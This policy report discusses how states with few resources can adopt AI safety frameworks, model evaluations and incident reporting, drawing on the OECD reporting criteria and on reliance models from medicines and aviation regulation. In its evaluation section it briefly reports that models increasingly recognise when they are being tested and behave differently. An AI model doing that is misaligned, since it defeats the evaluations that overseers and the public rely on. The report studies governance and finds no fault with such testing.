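# How states with few resources implement international recommendations on AI safety frameworks, evaluation and incident reporting

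## What states are asked to do and what it takes

Since 2019, international organisations have regularly issued advice to governments on artificial intelligence. Much of their advice on safety is to adopt a safety framework, have AI models tested, and collect reports of incidents in which AI does harm. Following this advice is voluntary, and it takes specialised staff, money, legal powers and some influence over the foreign companies that build the models. A low-resource state, as the term is used here, is one whose institutions, staff, budget or technical means fall well short of what a recommendation assumes. Researchers and officials disagree about what such a state should do.

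Suppose the communications ministry of a lower-middle-income country has six people with technical training, who also look after spectrum licences and the government's websites. Within a year, the ministry receives a paper recommending that it adopt an AI safety framework, an invitation to follow international practice in testing models, and a form for reporting AI incidents. Meanwhile, the country's public hospitals have started using a chatbot built on an American company's model to translate between doctors and patients.

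### The three tasks

A safety framework is a set of rules for identifying and limiting serious AI risks. The term covers two different kinds of document, one of which is written by companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The company names capabilities it considers dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice develop a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. It promises particular safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, which the company also sets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found no standardised tests or outside verification behind these thresholds.

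A state's framework, unlike a developer's, sets out which uses of AI the government will treat as risky, what the suppliers and users of those systems owe the public, and which office checks that they comply. A health ministry might learn from a developer's framework whether the model behind a hospital chatbot could assist a cyberattack, but not who is responsible for a mistranslated prescription. To run its own framework, the ministry needs a legal basis for instructing hospitals and suppliers, an inventory of the systems in use, and someone with time to keep it current. The two kinds of framework overlap when a government makes developers' promises compulsory, and Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

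A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do or does under given conditions. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Evaluators also use red-teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and field-testing, in which they observe the system in real use. All of these methods can mislead. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and that the risk is not necessarily low just because a red team finds no problems.

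To evaluate the chatbot, the ministry would need access to the model, test questions in the languages that patients speak, computing power, and staff who can tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the test. Anyone with a budget can send questions to a commercial model and score the answers, but examining a closed model's internals, for instance to check for deception, requires the developer's consent. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the ministry needs no consent but does need the hardware.

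Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which AI has caused harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), give a definition. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

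- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an AI hazard. The Scientific Panel reports that machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has replaced "antibiotics" with "insecticides" in a sentence telling a patient "You have been given intravenous antibiotics." The ministry would have a hazard to record if the hospital chatbot made that mistake and a nurse caught it, but an incident if the patient refused the drip and fell gravely ill.

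Writing the form is the easy part of setting up incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons for the United States from nine case studies in safety-critical industries, identifies seven ways such systems differ: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the types of incident, whether near misses count as well as actual harm, how the authorities enforce reporting, whether reporters may stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. A government that wants to require reports, not just accept voluntary ones, has to set in law who receives a report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody submits it. The work after a report arrives would probably strain the six officials most, because someone has to read it, call the hospital, press the supplier for an explanation and warn the other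 hospitals that use the same tool.

### Who makes the recommendations

Five sources matter most. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, issued AI principles in 2019 and has since added a common incident-reporting form that countries may adapt to their own laws. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, connects institutes in the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for testers.

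The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, sets out 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct with 11 actions, mainly for developers. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)'s web page *Hiroshima AI Process*, 66 countries and regions belonged to the process's Friends Group in March 2026, and 25 organisations had published reports on their own conduct by May. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest nominal reach, with the backing of 194 member states. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), UNESCO has worked with nearly 60 countries to assess their readiness to apply it.

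At the UN, the Scientific Panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and governments discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

All of this is voluntary for states, and the Hiroshima code is also voluntary for companies. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful for aligning technical practice among everyone else. Binding duties come from national or regional law, or from a treaty that a state has ratified, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The tone of the advice is nonetheless urgent. A week before the Geneva meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", in remarks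 published by the United Nations (2026), but he did not specify in that message what a ministry with few technicians should do first.

### Four parts of capacity

Implementation capacity is a state's ability to carry out a rule it has adopted. It consists of skills, money, legal authority and leverage over foreign companies. A shortage of any one can prevent a state from implementing a recommendation, even if it has enough of the other three.

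*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa and illustrates the skills that evaluation can require. A widely used test for social bias in language models has no questions about caste, so evaluators in India adapted it. Before they could run an experiment, they went through the question templates by hand and hired annotators to check that the questions made sense locally. They then translated the set into seven Indian languages, had human translators verify the automated translations, and devised new metrics. The work required linguists, annotators and people who understand measurement, though no frontier science. It also took months, which a small team can seldom spare.

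Money is a constraint even where the skills exist. Dias reports that access to closed models through their programming interfaces can cost thousands of US dollars, and that only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running AI. Thousands of dollars would be a minor expense for a developer, but in the ministry it competes for funding with everything else the six officials do.

Without legal authority, the ministry can ask for information but cannot demand it. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require providers of high-risk systems on the European market to report serious incidents, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the EU has since adopted a package that defers parts of its AI legislation. A ministry without a comparable law depends on suppliers to report voluntarily, and suppliers concerned about their reputations have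 a reason not to.

A state needs leverage to make a foreign company comply with a law it could otherwise disregard. The Scientific Panel found that even governments that employ expert testers mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A large market gives a state some leverage. By Dias's figures, India supplies 16 percent of visitors to ChatGPT and Brazil 5.8 percent, the largest shares after the United States, and a company would be reluctant to leave either market. A country with a few hundred thousand users cannot credibly threaten a company with the loss of its market, and may rely on that company for the service it wants to regulate.

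Outsiders can supply some parts of a state's capacity more easily than others. A donor can pay for computing power and train testers, but only the country's own lawmakers can give the ministry power to compel a report, and training cannot enlarge a small market. Proposals for international help therefore need to be checked against what the country lacks.

### Which states have the problem

The terms "Global South" and "middle powers" are common in writing on this subject, but neither refers specifically to states with few resources. Dias uses "Global South" for emerging markets and developing economies, as classified by the International Monetary Fund, and values the term because it points to a shared history of colonialism and dependency. That group includes China, which has 15 percent of the world's AI chip clusters, and countries that have none. Researchers at Fudan University recommend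 phased pathways for "capacity-constrained countries" as part of a wider programme for the Global South, which implies that countries in the group are not all equally constrained.

"Middle power" describes a state's rank. Chatham House distinguishes middle powers from both the two AI superpowers and developing countries, and sees Britain, with its strong base in safety research, as well placed to rally them. Some states, most clearly India, fit more than one label. Wealthy states can also lack expertise. According to the Scientific Panel, most governments in advanced economies don't have the technical staff to keep up with the technology. Whether a state is low-resource therefore depends on the task. A small rich state may have excellent courts and hospitals but still lack the resources to test a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. A programme that selects countries by the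 label "Global South" may well fund states that already have testers, and advice for middle powers may assume that a ministry has an institute when it does not.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives the best-known figure on who takes part in AI diplomacy: 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none of the seven non-UN initiatives the body chose to examine. The seven members of the G7 were party to all of them. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

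| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The choice of initiatives partly explains this result. Only G7 members can be party to a G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven, and the body left out regional initiatives and UN instruments such as the UNESCO Recommendation. Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* objects that there is nothing ominous in G7 members taking the lead, since AI has advanced most in their countries. That explains why G7 members scored highest, but it does less to explain why 48 African states were party to none of the seven initiatives, five of which included countries outside the G7 and the G20.

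Nobody seems to have repeated the count. The Scientific Panel gave the same number in July 2026, citing a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development body, but made the stronger claim that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That was out of date within days, when the Global Dialogue convened all 193 UN member states. Other groupings have also grown. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* reports that 91 countries and organisations back the declaration from India's February 2026 AI summit. On 16 July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ten of them are African. Only six African states were party to anything in the 2024 sample, so at least four of those ten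 must come from the 118.

A new count that included these groupings would be lower, but it would be a poor guide to how many states are taking up safety recommendations. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration under a US supply-chain initiative that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government can also sign any of these texts without adding testers to its ministry.

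### Four views of what to do

States with few resources could respond to international AI safety recommendations in several ways. One is for every state to adopt the same minimum rules, with richer states and international bodies supplying the money and expertise that poorer states lack. Another is to rely on tests that better-equipped authorities have already done, while keeping responsibility for the national decision, and to share with neighbours the institutions that no single country could run well. A state could also start with the harms its people already suffer, give those people a structured role in making the rules, and adopt whichever international recommendations help. Or it could put development first, using scarce staff and money for connectivity, skills and useful applications, and leave most AI-specific safety rules for later.

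Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether a ministry that adopts a framework ends up with a working institution or only a document. Another is whether the results of a test run in English in London apply to a hospital chatbot that speaks Tigrinya. A third is whether anyone will report incidents to a weak office, and whether that office could act on the reports. Other questions are political, namely who pays and whose priorities prevail when the people a government consults want something the government does not.

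## The case for one common baseline with outside help

One reason to give every state the same minimum rules is that a few companies supply AI systems that people use in nearly every country, so governments can learn from failures elsewhere. They can do this only if other governments record failures in a form that they can read and compare. Many states can't yet keep such records, and supporters of this approach think the main reason is a lack of money, tools and trained people, which others could provide.

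The UN's leadership came close to this position in November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying "we need a common foundation for AI safety". According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, he wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for every country to implement them. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

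### The same models everywhere

Hospitals in other countries may well use the same model as the ministry's chatbot. If the model confuses antibiotics with insecticides in Tigrinya, it could endanger Eritrean patients in Sweden too. If a nurse reports the error and an official passes the report on, Swedish hospitals could avoid the same mistake.

Iradukunda (2026) makes this argument for Africa as a whole in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. African countries account for a small share of recorded incidents, and she thinks this harms other regions too. Developers offer many of the same models in Africa as elsewhere, so an African incident can expose a weakness before people in other regions run into it. She gives the example of an armed group in West and Central Africa that has used widely available AI models. Groups on other continents have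 access to the same models, and some belong to networks that share what they learn. Her other example is language. Researchers have found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. Many of these languages are African, and they also have speakers outside Africa.

Her examples show how a warning could help, but she describes no case in which an African report prevented harm elsewhere. The argument is also stronger for faults in the model itself, which may appear wherever people use it, than for mistakes in how a local supplier set up the chatbot, from which other countries can learn much less. Officials may not know which kind of failure they are dealing with until someone investigates.

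Reports from many places are still valuable for good reasons. Elham Tabassi, who co-chaired the expert group behind the OECD's reporting framework, said that nobody can reliably predict most of the worrying incidents before deployment, according to Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A person would have to be able to read Tigrinya to report an error in that language.

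Common rules might also change how companies behave. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, observe that the same system can face rigorous scrutiny in one country and almost none in another, and that companies take advantage of the difference. A shared minimum would narrow that gap and could give small states some leverage they lack alone. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at Bridgetown that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this power should be a condition of purchase. Companies would find that condition harder to refuse if dozens of countries set it than if Barbados did so alone.

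### Why the fields have to match

A study from India illustrates the problem with incompatible records. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database (657 incidents in May 2024) and the AIAAIC Repository (905). They submitted an incident to each, downloaded the public data and compared the fields. Only six matched: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC had 12 more fields, including country, sector and the name of the system. The AI Incident Database had a field for the people harmed, which AIAAIC lacked.

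Suppose one of the six officials wants to know whether medical chatbots have injured patients in other poor countries. She can sort AIAAIC's records by country and sector, but not by who was harmed. The AI Incident Database lets her look up who was harmed, but it has no field for country. If she merges the two databases, she keeps only the six fields they share and has to read hundreds of descriptions to find her answer.

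Both collections depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions, and the comparison predates the OECD framework, so it doesn't show how government systems would fare. But official templates also differ. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template focuses on identifying the exact product and leaves the root cause for a later report, whereas the OECD's includes detailed questions about causes from the start. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that those who report incidents also supply technical documentation on the model.

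Definitions of an incident also differ. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a mistranslation a nurse catches in time is only a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under the AI Incident Database's. The EU's AI Act would not require anyone to report it. Sidhu and colleagues consider inconsistent definitions a bigger problem than competing ways of classifying incidents, because a definition determines who has to report, while a database can apply several classifications to one event. If they are right, a common baseline can be fairly small. States would need to agree on what counts as an incident and which core facts to record, and could classify the recorded incidents as they liked.

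### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD framework is the most developed attempt at such a core. Perset and colleagues began with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory.

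| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
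| People and planet (3) | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which OECD AI principles are relevant |
| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | The system's task; its level of autonomy |
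| Other information (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

To report the mistranslation, the nurse would write a title and description, identify herself and attach a screenshot. She would then choose the severity, the type of harm and the chatbot's link to the event from set lists. The severity levels are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The types of harm include physical, psychological and economic harm. She could mark the chatbot as a direct cause or a contributing factor, or choose overreliance if a doctor had trusted the translation without checking it.

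She could leave out the date, the country and the name of the model. That makes sense in a form open to anyone, since a patient may not know which model is behind a chatbot. But it makes the form less useful as an early warning, because two ministries could each submit a complete report about the same model and neither would find the other's unless someone had named the model in the description.

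States can correct this themselves, because Perset and colleagues allow them to make more criteria mandatory in their national versions. The framework specifies what a report contains and leaves the rest to national law, including whether reporting is compulsory, who must report and how the authorities respond. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets its own deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. A state that already collects other kinds of reports can keep its system, since the OECD intends its framework to complement national schemes.

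Perset and colleagues urge countries to align before they set up reporting schemes, because converting them afterwards would be costly. A low-resource state with no incident records has an advantage here because it has nothing to convert, though it would still have to keep up with later changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor has no explicit fields for the failure modes of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. The 29 criteria include autonomy and interaction between systems, but both are optional.

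### What others could supply

The gap in resources is large. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Gill cites the *World Development Report 2026* as finding that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Richer states have a selfish reason to help close this gap. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) point out in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that when a regulator in Southeast Asia cannot evaluate a frontier model, everyone has more trouble detecting and responding to the model's failures.

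The most detailed recent proposal is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by a group mainly from Chinese institutions. For evaluation, it recommends common protocols for classifying risks, describing test conditions and presenting results, along with benchmarks and datasets that countries develop jointly. Countries would first exchange methods and test together, and only later consider accepting one another's results. For incidents, it suggests named contacts in each country, joint emergency exercises and a few common reporting fields, such as the system involved.

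The same proposal recommends cheap public tools, materials in local languages, regional training and long-term technical support. Local staff should help to develop the tools and be able to maintain them. Donors and recipients would judge the programme partly by whether people use and update what they receive, which is a more demanding test than counting the officials who attended a workshop. The six officials, for example, would receive a translation benchmark that they could extend themselves when the hospital adopted a new model.

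Other proposals are similar but less detailed. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres spoke at Bridgetown of comparable assessments, common terminology and stronger national capacity to test AI in local conditions. A UN-supported network of 27 centres in five regions could presumably do some of the training, but the global fund that Guterres has proposed to pay for capacity-building has no named donors. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 includes a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a platform of tools and benchmarks that anyone could adapt.

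Rich states may be unable to give poor ones much of what they lack. Many potential donors have little incident reporting of their own to pass on. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, and found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Outsiders also cannot supply legal authority. Supporters of outside help can reply that tools and training are at least a start, but whether such help produces working institutions is disputed.

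### Who wrote the baseline

The main political objection is that low-resource states had little part in writing the rules they are now supposed to adopt. Perset and colleagues acknowledge contributors from the governments of India, Brazil, Mexico and Türkiye as well as richer countries, but none from an African government. Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. Bąk and colleagues want governments and researchers outside the rich world to shape risk frameworks rather than adopt ones written by AI companies or Northern institutions.

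The form itself gives the objection some support. None of its 29 criteria records the language in which people were using the system, so the most useful fact about the Tigrinya error would appear only in free text. The list of affected groups includes children and trade unions, but speakers of a minority language would have to go under "other". The OECD made such gaps more likely by including ten criteria because they already appeared in existing schemes. One of those schemes was the AI Incident Database, and Agarwal and Nene found that its leading sources were American and European news outlets. Wider authorship might not have been enough to fix this, however, since two officials from India, which has hundreds of languages, contributed and the form still has no field for language.

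Defenders of the baseline reply that it is only a minimum, so a health ministry can add a language field at any time. Tabassi argues that well-designed standards can be flexible enough to serve several regulatory regimes. Guterres has also said he does not want a single model for every country.

Demand for common rules also comes from outside the rich countries. Agarwal, who works for India's communications ministry, and Nene want the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to develop standard frameworks for incident reporting. Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability" at the July Dialogue in Geneva, starting with shared terms, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods, according to a United Nations transcript. Costa Rica has belonged to the OECD since 2021, so its support is weak evidence of how non-members see the organisation. The World Internet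 Conference's proposal is better evidence of the OECD framework's wider appeal, because it draws on that framework and its contributors include people from Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Future revisions could also involve more governments. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in an AI discussion before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

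Adding its own fields helps a state analyse its own records more than those of other countries. If only Ethiopia adds a language field to its incident form, its officials can count translation errors in Tigrinya at home but cannot search for them in reports from Sweden. That search would require a language field in the common core, which Ethiopia cannot change alone.

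## The case for relying on other states' tests and sharing institutions

A common incident form helps governments learn from failures, but a ministry also has to decide whether a hospital should use the chatbot. For that it needs test results, which it may not have to produce itself. It could practise reliance, which means using another authority's assessment but still making its own decision. An institute with testers, computing power and access to the developer would examine the model. The six officials would decide which conversations the chatbot may translate, who checks a dosage, and what hospital staff do when the chatbot fails.

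The first reason for this division of labour is that most governments can neither control frontier developers nor test their models thoroughly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers places from France to Kenya that host no frontier developer. None of them can license or tax the companies whose models their people use. Thorough testing also takes far more staff than a small ministry has. The EU's AI Office, the sole enforcer of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, employs more than 125 people, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. If six officials repeated a fraction of its work, they would probably learn little new about the model, and nobody would be left to check how a local hospital uses it.

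Some test results are useful even to a ministry that never tests the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). A ministry can respond by telling hospitals to update their software and keep offline copies of patient records. It doesn't need to repeat the test, because the danger comes from what attackers anywhere could do with the model. Other states' results are harder to rely on for the chatbot's translations, because their safety also depends on the hospital, the supplier's settings and the patients' language.

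### Leicht's argument for working on deployment

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues on more political grounds for leaving frontier models to others. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) is addressed to people who campaign on AI safety outside the United States and China. Much of their work is aimed at changing how American and Chinese companies develop models, through domestic laws with foreign reach, treaties or diplomatic pressure. Leicht wants them to stop this work and focus on how their own countries use AI and cope with its effects.

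He thinks foreign pressure no longer works. The EU's data protection law changed companies' behaviour abroad partly because technical officials settled much of it before politicians took notice, whereas politicians now follow AI from the start. If a European rule became a burden, a developer could ask the US government to push back. He also doesn't see how a UN text could restrain a US administration that regards control over AI development as a strategic necessity. Governments with little influence in Washington are also reluctant to use it on a global cause, and campaigners who ask them to do so lose the standing to advise them on anything else.

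A country that cannot change a model can still prepare to defend itself against criminals who use it. Leicht expects misuse to do early and severe damage where governments have been slow to act. Leicht and Ball (2026) are more optimistic in *The Race Worth Winning*, where they argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

All this concerns advanced economies. *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht's essay of July 2026, discusses low- and middle-income countries only briefly. He thinks their task is harder in many ways, though they have fewer strategic assets to misuse. His premise applies even more to them, because small states have less influence over developers than the EU has. His remedies are harder to transfer, since he suggests that Europe's rearmament could pay for defensive technology, and the six officials have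 no such budget. A government that leaves models alone also still has to find out what they can do, and relying on other states' tests is the cheapest way to do that.

The rules governments have enacted so far resemble the division of labour he recommends. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction has a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. Existing duties fall on those who deploy, buy or distribute AI systems, often under laws that predate general-purpose AI. This may reflect weakness more than strategy, and some governments want to go further. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

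### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Medicines regulators, both large and small, have practised reliance for years, and the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on it in 2021. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a generic HIV medicine in Namibia, and WHO has already assessed the product under its prequalification programme, which checks medicines for UN agencies and other buyers. The Namibian regulator would take six steps.

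1. It chooses an authority to trust. Here that is WHO, but it could be a national regulator whose performance WHO has examined and listed.
2. It obtains the assessment. A public summary is too thin for this, so the manufacturer consents to WHO sharing the full assessment and inspection reports in confidence.
3. It confirms that the product is the same. The composition, strength, manufacturing site and process on the Namibian application should match those in the reports.
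4. It checks local conditions. A shelf life that holds in a temperate warehouse may not hold in a hot clinic, and doctors may prescribe the medicine alongside different drugs.
5. It decides. WHO's procedure aims for a decision within 90 days, and the regulator remains free to refuse.
6. It monitors the product, which includes collecting reports of side effects and following any changes the manufacturer makes.

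The first step is easier because WHO grades regulators on a scale of four maturity levels. At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system. At level 2 the system performs part of its essential functions, at level 3 it is stable and works well, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving. In the early 2020s fewer than a third of WHO's 194 member states had reached level 3. At least nine African regulators had reached it by the end of 2025, starting with Tanzania's in 2018.

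A regulator below level 3 can still rely on others, and has the most to gain. But it needs someone on staff who can read a technical report and notice, for example, that the factory described is not the one on the application form. Reliance saves the cost of repeating laboratory work and inspections, but the relying country must still carry out the steps that need local knowledge and legal power.

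### Sharing reviewers and inspectors

Countries can also pool the work. In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to review medicines together under the name ZaZiBoNa. One regulator drafts an assessment and a second reviews it. Assessors from the participating countries then meet, agree on questions for the manufacturer and eventually make a recommendation. The scheme assessed nearly 300 products in roughly its first six years and has since opened to the other members of the 16-state Southern African Development Community.

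Each country still decides on each medicine itself, so a joint recommendation can wait in a national office for months. Some manufacturers also filed different dossiers in different countries, so regulators could not be sure they were all reviewing the same product.

The African Medicines Agency, a continental body based in Kigali, has taken longer to set up. It is meant to coordinate joint reviews and support national regulators, not replace them. The African Union adopted the agency's treaty in February 2019, and it came into force in November 2021, after 15 countries had ratified it. The agency got its first director-general only in 2025, six years after the treaty was adopted, by which time about 30 of the union's 55 members had ratified it. An African AI testing institute on the same timetable would open after several generations of models had been released and replaced. ZaZiBoNa began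 with four existing regulators, and copying that approach looks quicker.

In aviation, the 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if these meet international minimum standards. Most countries therefore relied on American certification when they let the Boeing 737 MAX fly. After a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia in March 2019, China grounded the model two days before the United States did. Regulators that had relied on the American assessment could ground the aircraft without waiting for the Americans because they had kept the legal power to do so.

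States still need inspectors to check airlines and airports at home, and inspectors are expensive to train and easy for airlines to hire away. Small states share inspectors in several ways. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office sends inspectors to ten island states, whose own authorities issue the certificates. East African countries lend one another inspectors through a common agency. The six independent states of the Eastern Caribbean have gone furthest and share a single civil aviation authority.

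The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited states' oversight of aviation safety since 1999. Its auditors examine eight elements, ranging from basic legislation to how a state resolves safety problems, and express the result as a percentage. The world average was a little under 70 percent in the early 2020s. States tend to score lowest on qualified technical staff, a shortage that regional bodies try to relieve. But the audits are weak evidence that these bodies succeed, because a state's score can also rise with a new law or a donor's training programme. Sharing an institution also exposes every member to its failures, as when the US aviation regulator lowered its rating of the Eastern Caribbean authority in 2020 and the downgrade applied to all six states.

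### Where the comparison breaks down

A medicines regulator can obtain a full report because the manufacturer cannot lawfully sell without the regulator's approval. The ministry has no such power over chatbot companies. A hospital can open an account without the ministry's approval, and the developer may never learn that the country's officials wanted to see test results. The ministry has some leverage through public purchasing, since it can refuse to pay for a system that comes without test results, but this does not cover doctors who use a free chatbot on their own phones.

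The reports are also harder to obtain. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI publish summaries of their model reports, describing the risk assessment and safeguards in general terms. The full reports go to the AI Office. A ministry outside Europe has no right to them, and AI has no established counterpart to WHO's arrangement for sharing full reports in confidence.

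Even with a full report, the ministry would have to complete the third step and confirm that its product is the same as the one tested. Unlike tablets from an approved factory, which have a fixed formula, an AI model may change several times a year, and a supplier can alter its behaviour further by adding instructions, filters or training of its own. CEPS reports that Anthropic shared Mythos with a select group of organisations, then released Fable 5, a version with stronger guardrails, to the public. A score for Mythos on hacking tasks would therefore be a poor guide to how readily Fable 5 would help a hacker. The ministry would need to know which of the two models its chatbot used and what changes the supplier had made to it.

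Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests a partial solution in which every evaluation summary would state the model version, how much access the evaluators had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in another country could then judge whether the evaluation met its own standard without commissioning a second one. Governments would have to agree only on what a summary contains, and could still disagree about how safe a model must be. Christoph expects the idea to appeal most to countries that import AI. Countries that want to build it may prefer to pay for their own evaluations to train local testers.

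Better reports would not give states access to the models. Leicht recounts that when Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected users in April 2026, they included no firms or governments from outside the United States, and that the US government intervened when the company wanted to extend the list. By mid-June the US government had ordered both Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's release. A state that relies on tests by an allied institute therefore depends on that institute's access, which a third government may be able to cut off. At a roundtable on AI safety summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, panellists asked for safety institutes in Africa and for African access to models for evaluation, without which the institutes would achieve little.

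No one grades AI institutes as WHO grades medicines regulators, so a ministry has to choose which ones to trust by reputation, which is a poor guide to their legal powers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. A state that relies on another country's tests therefore cannot assume that anyone has fixed a model shown to be dangerous.

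### What the evaluation network offers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a common source of AI tests. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not rich, and no member is from Latin America or South Asia. The United Kingdom coordinates the network in 2026.

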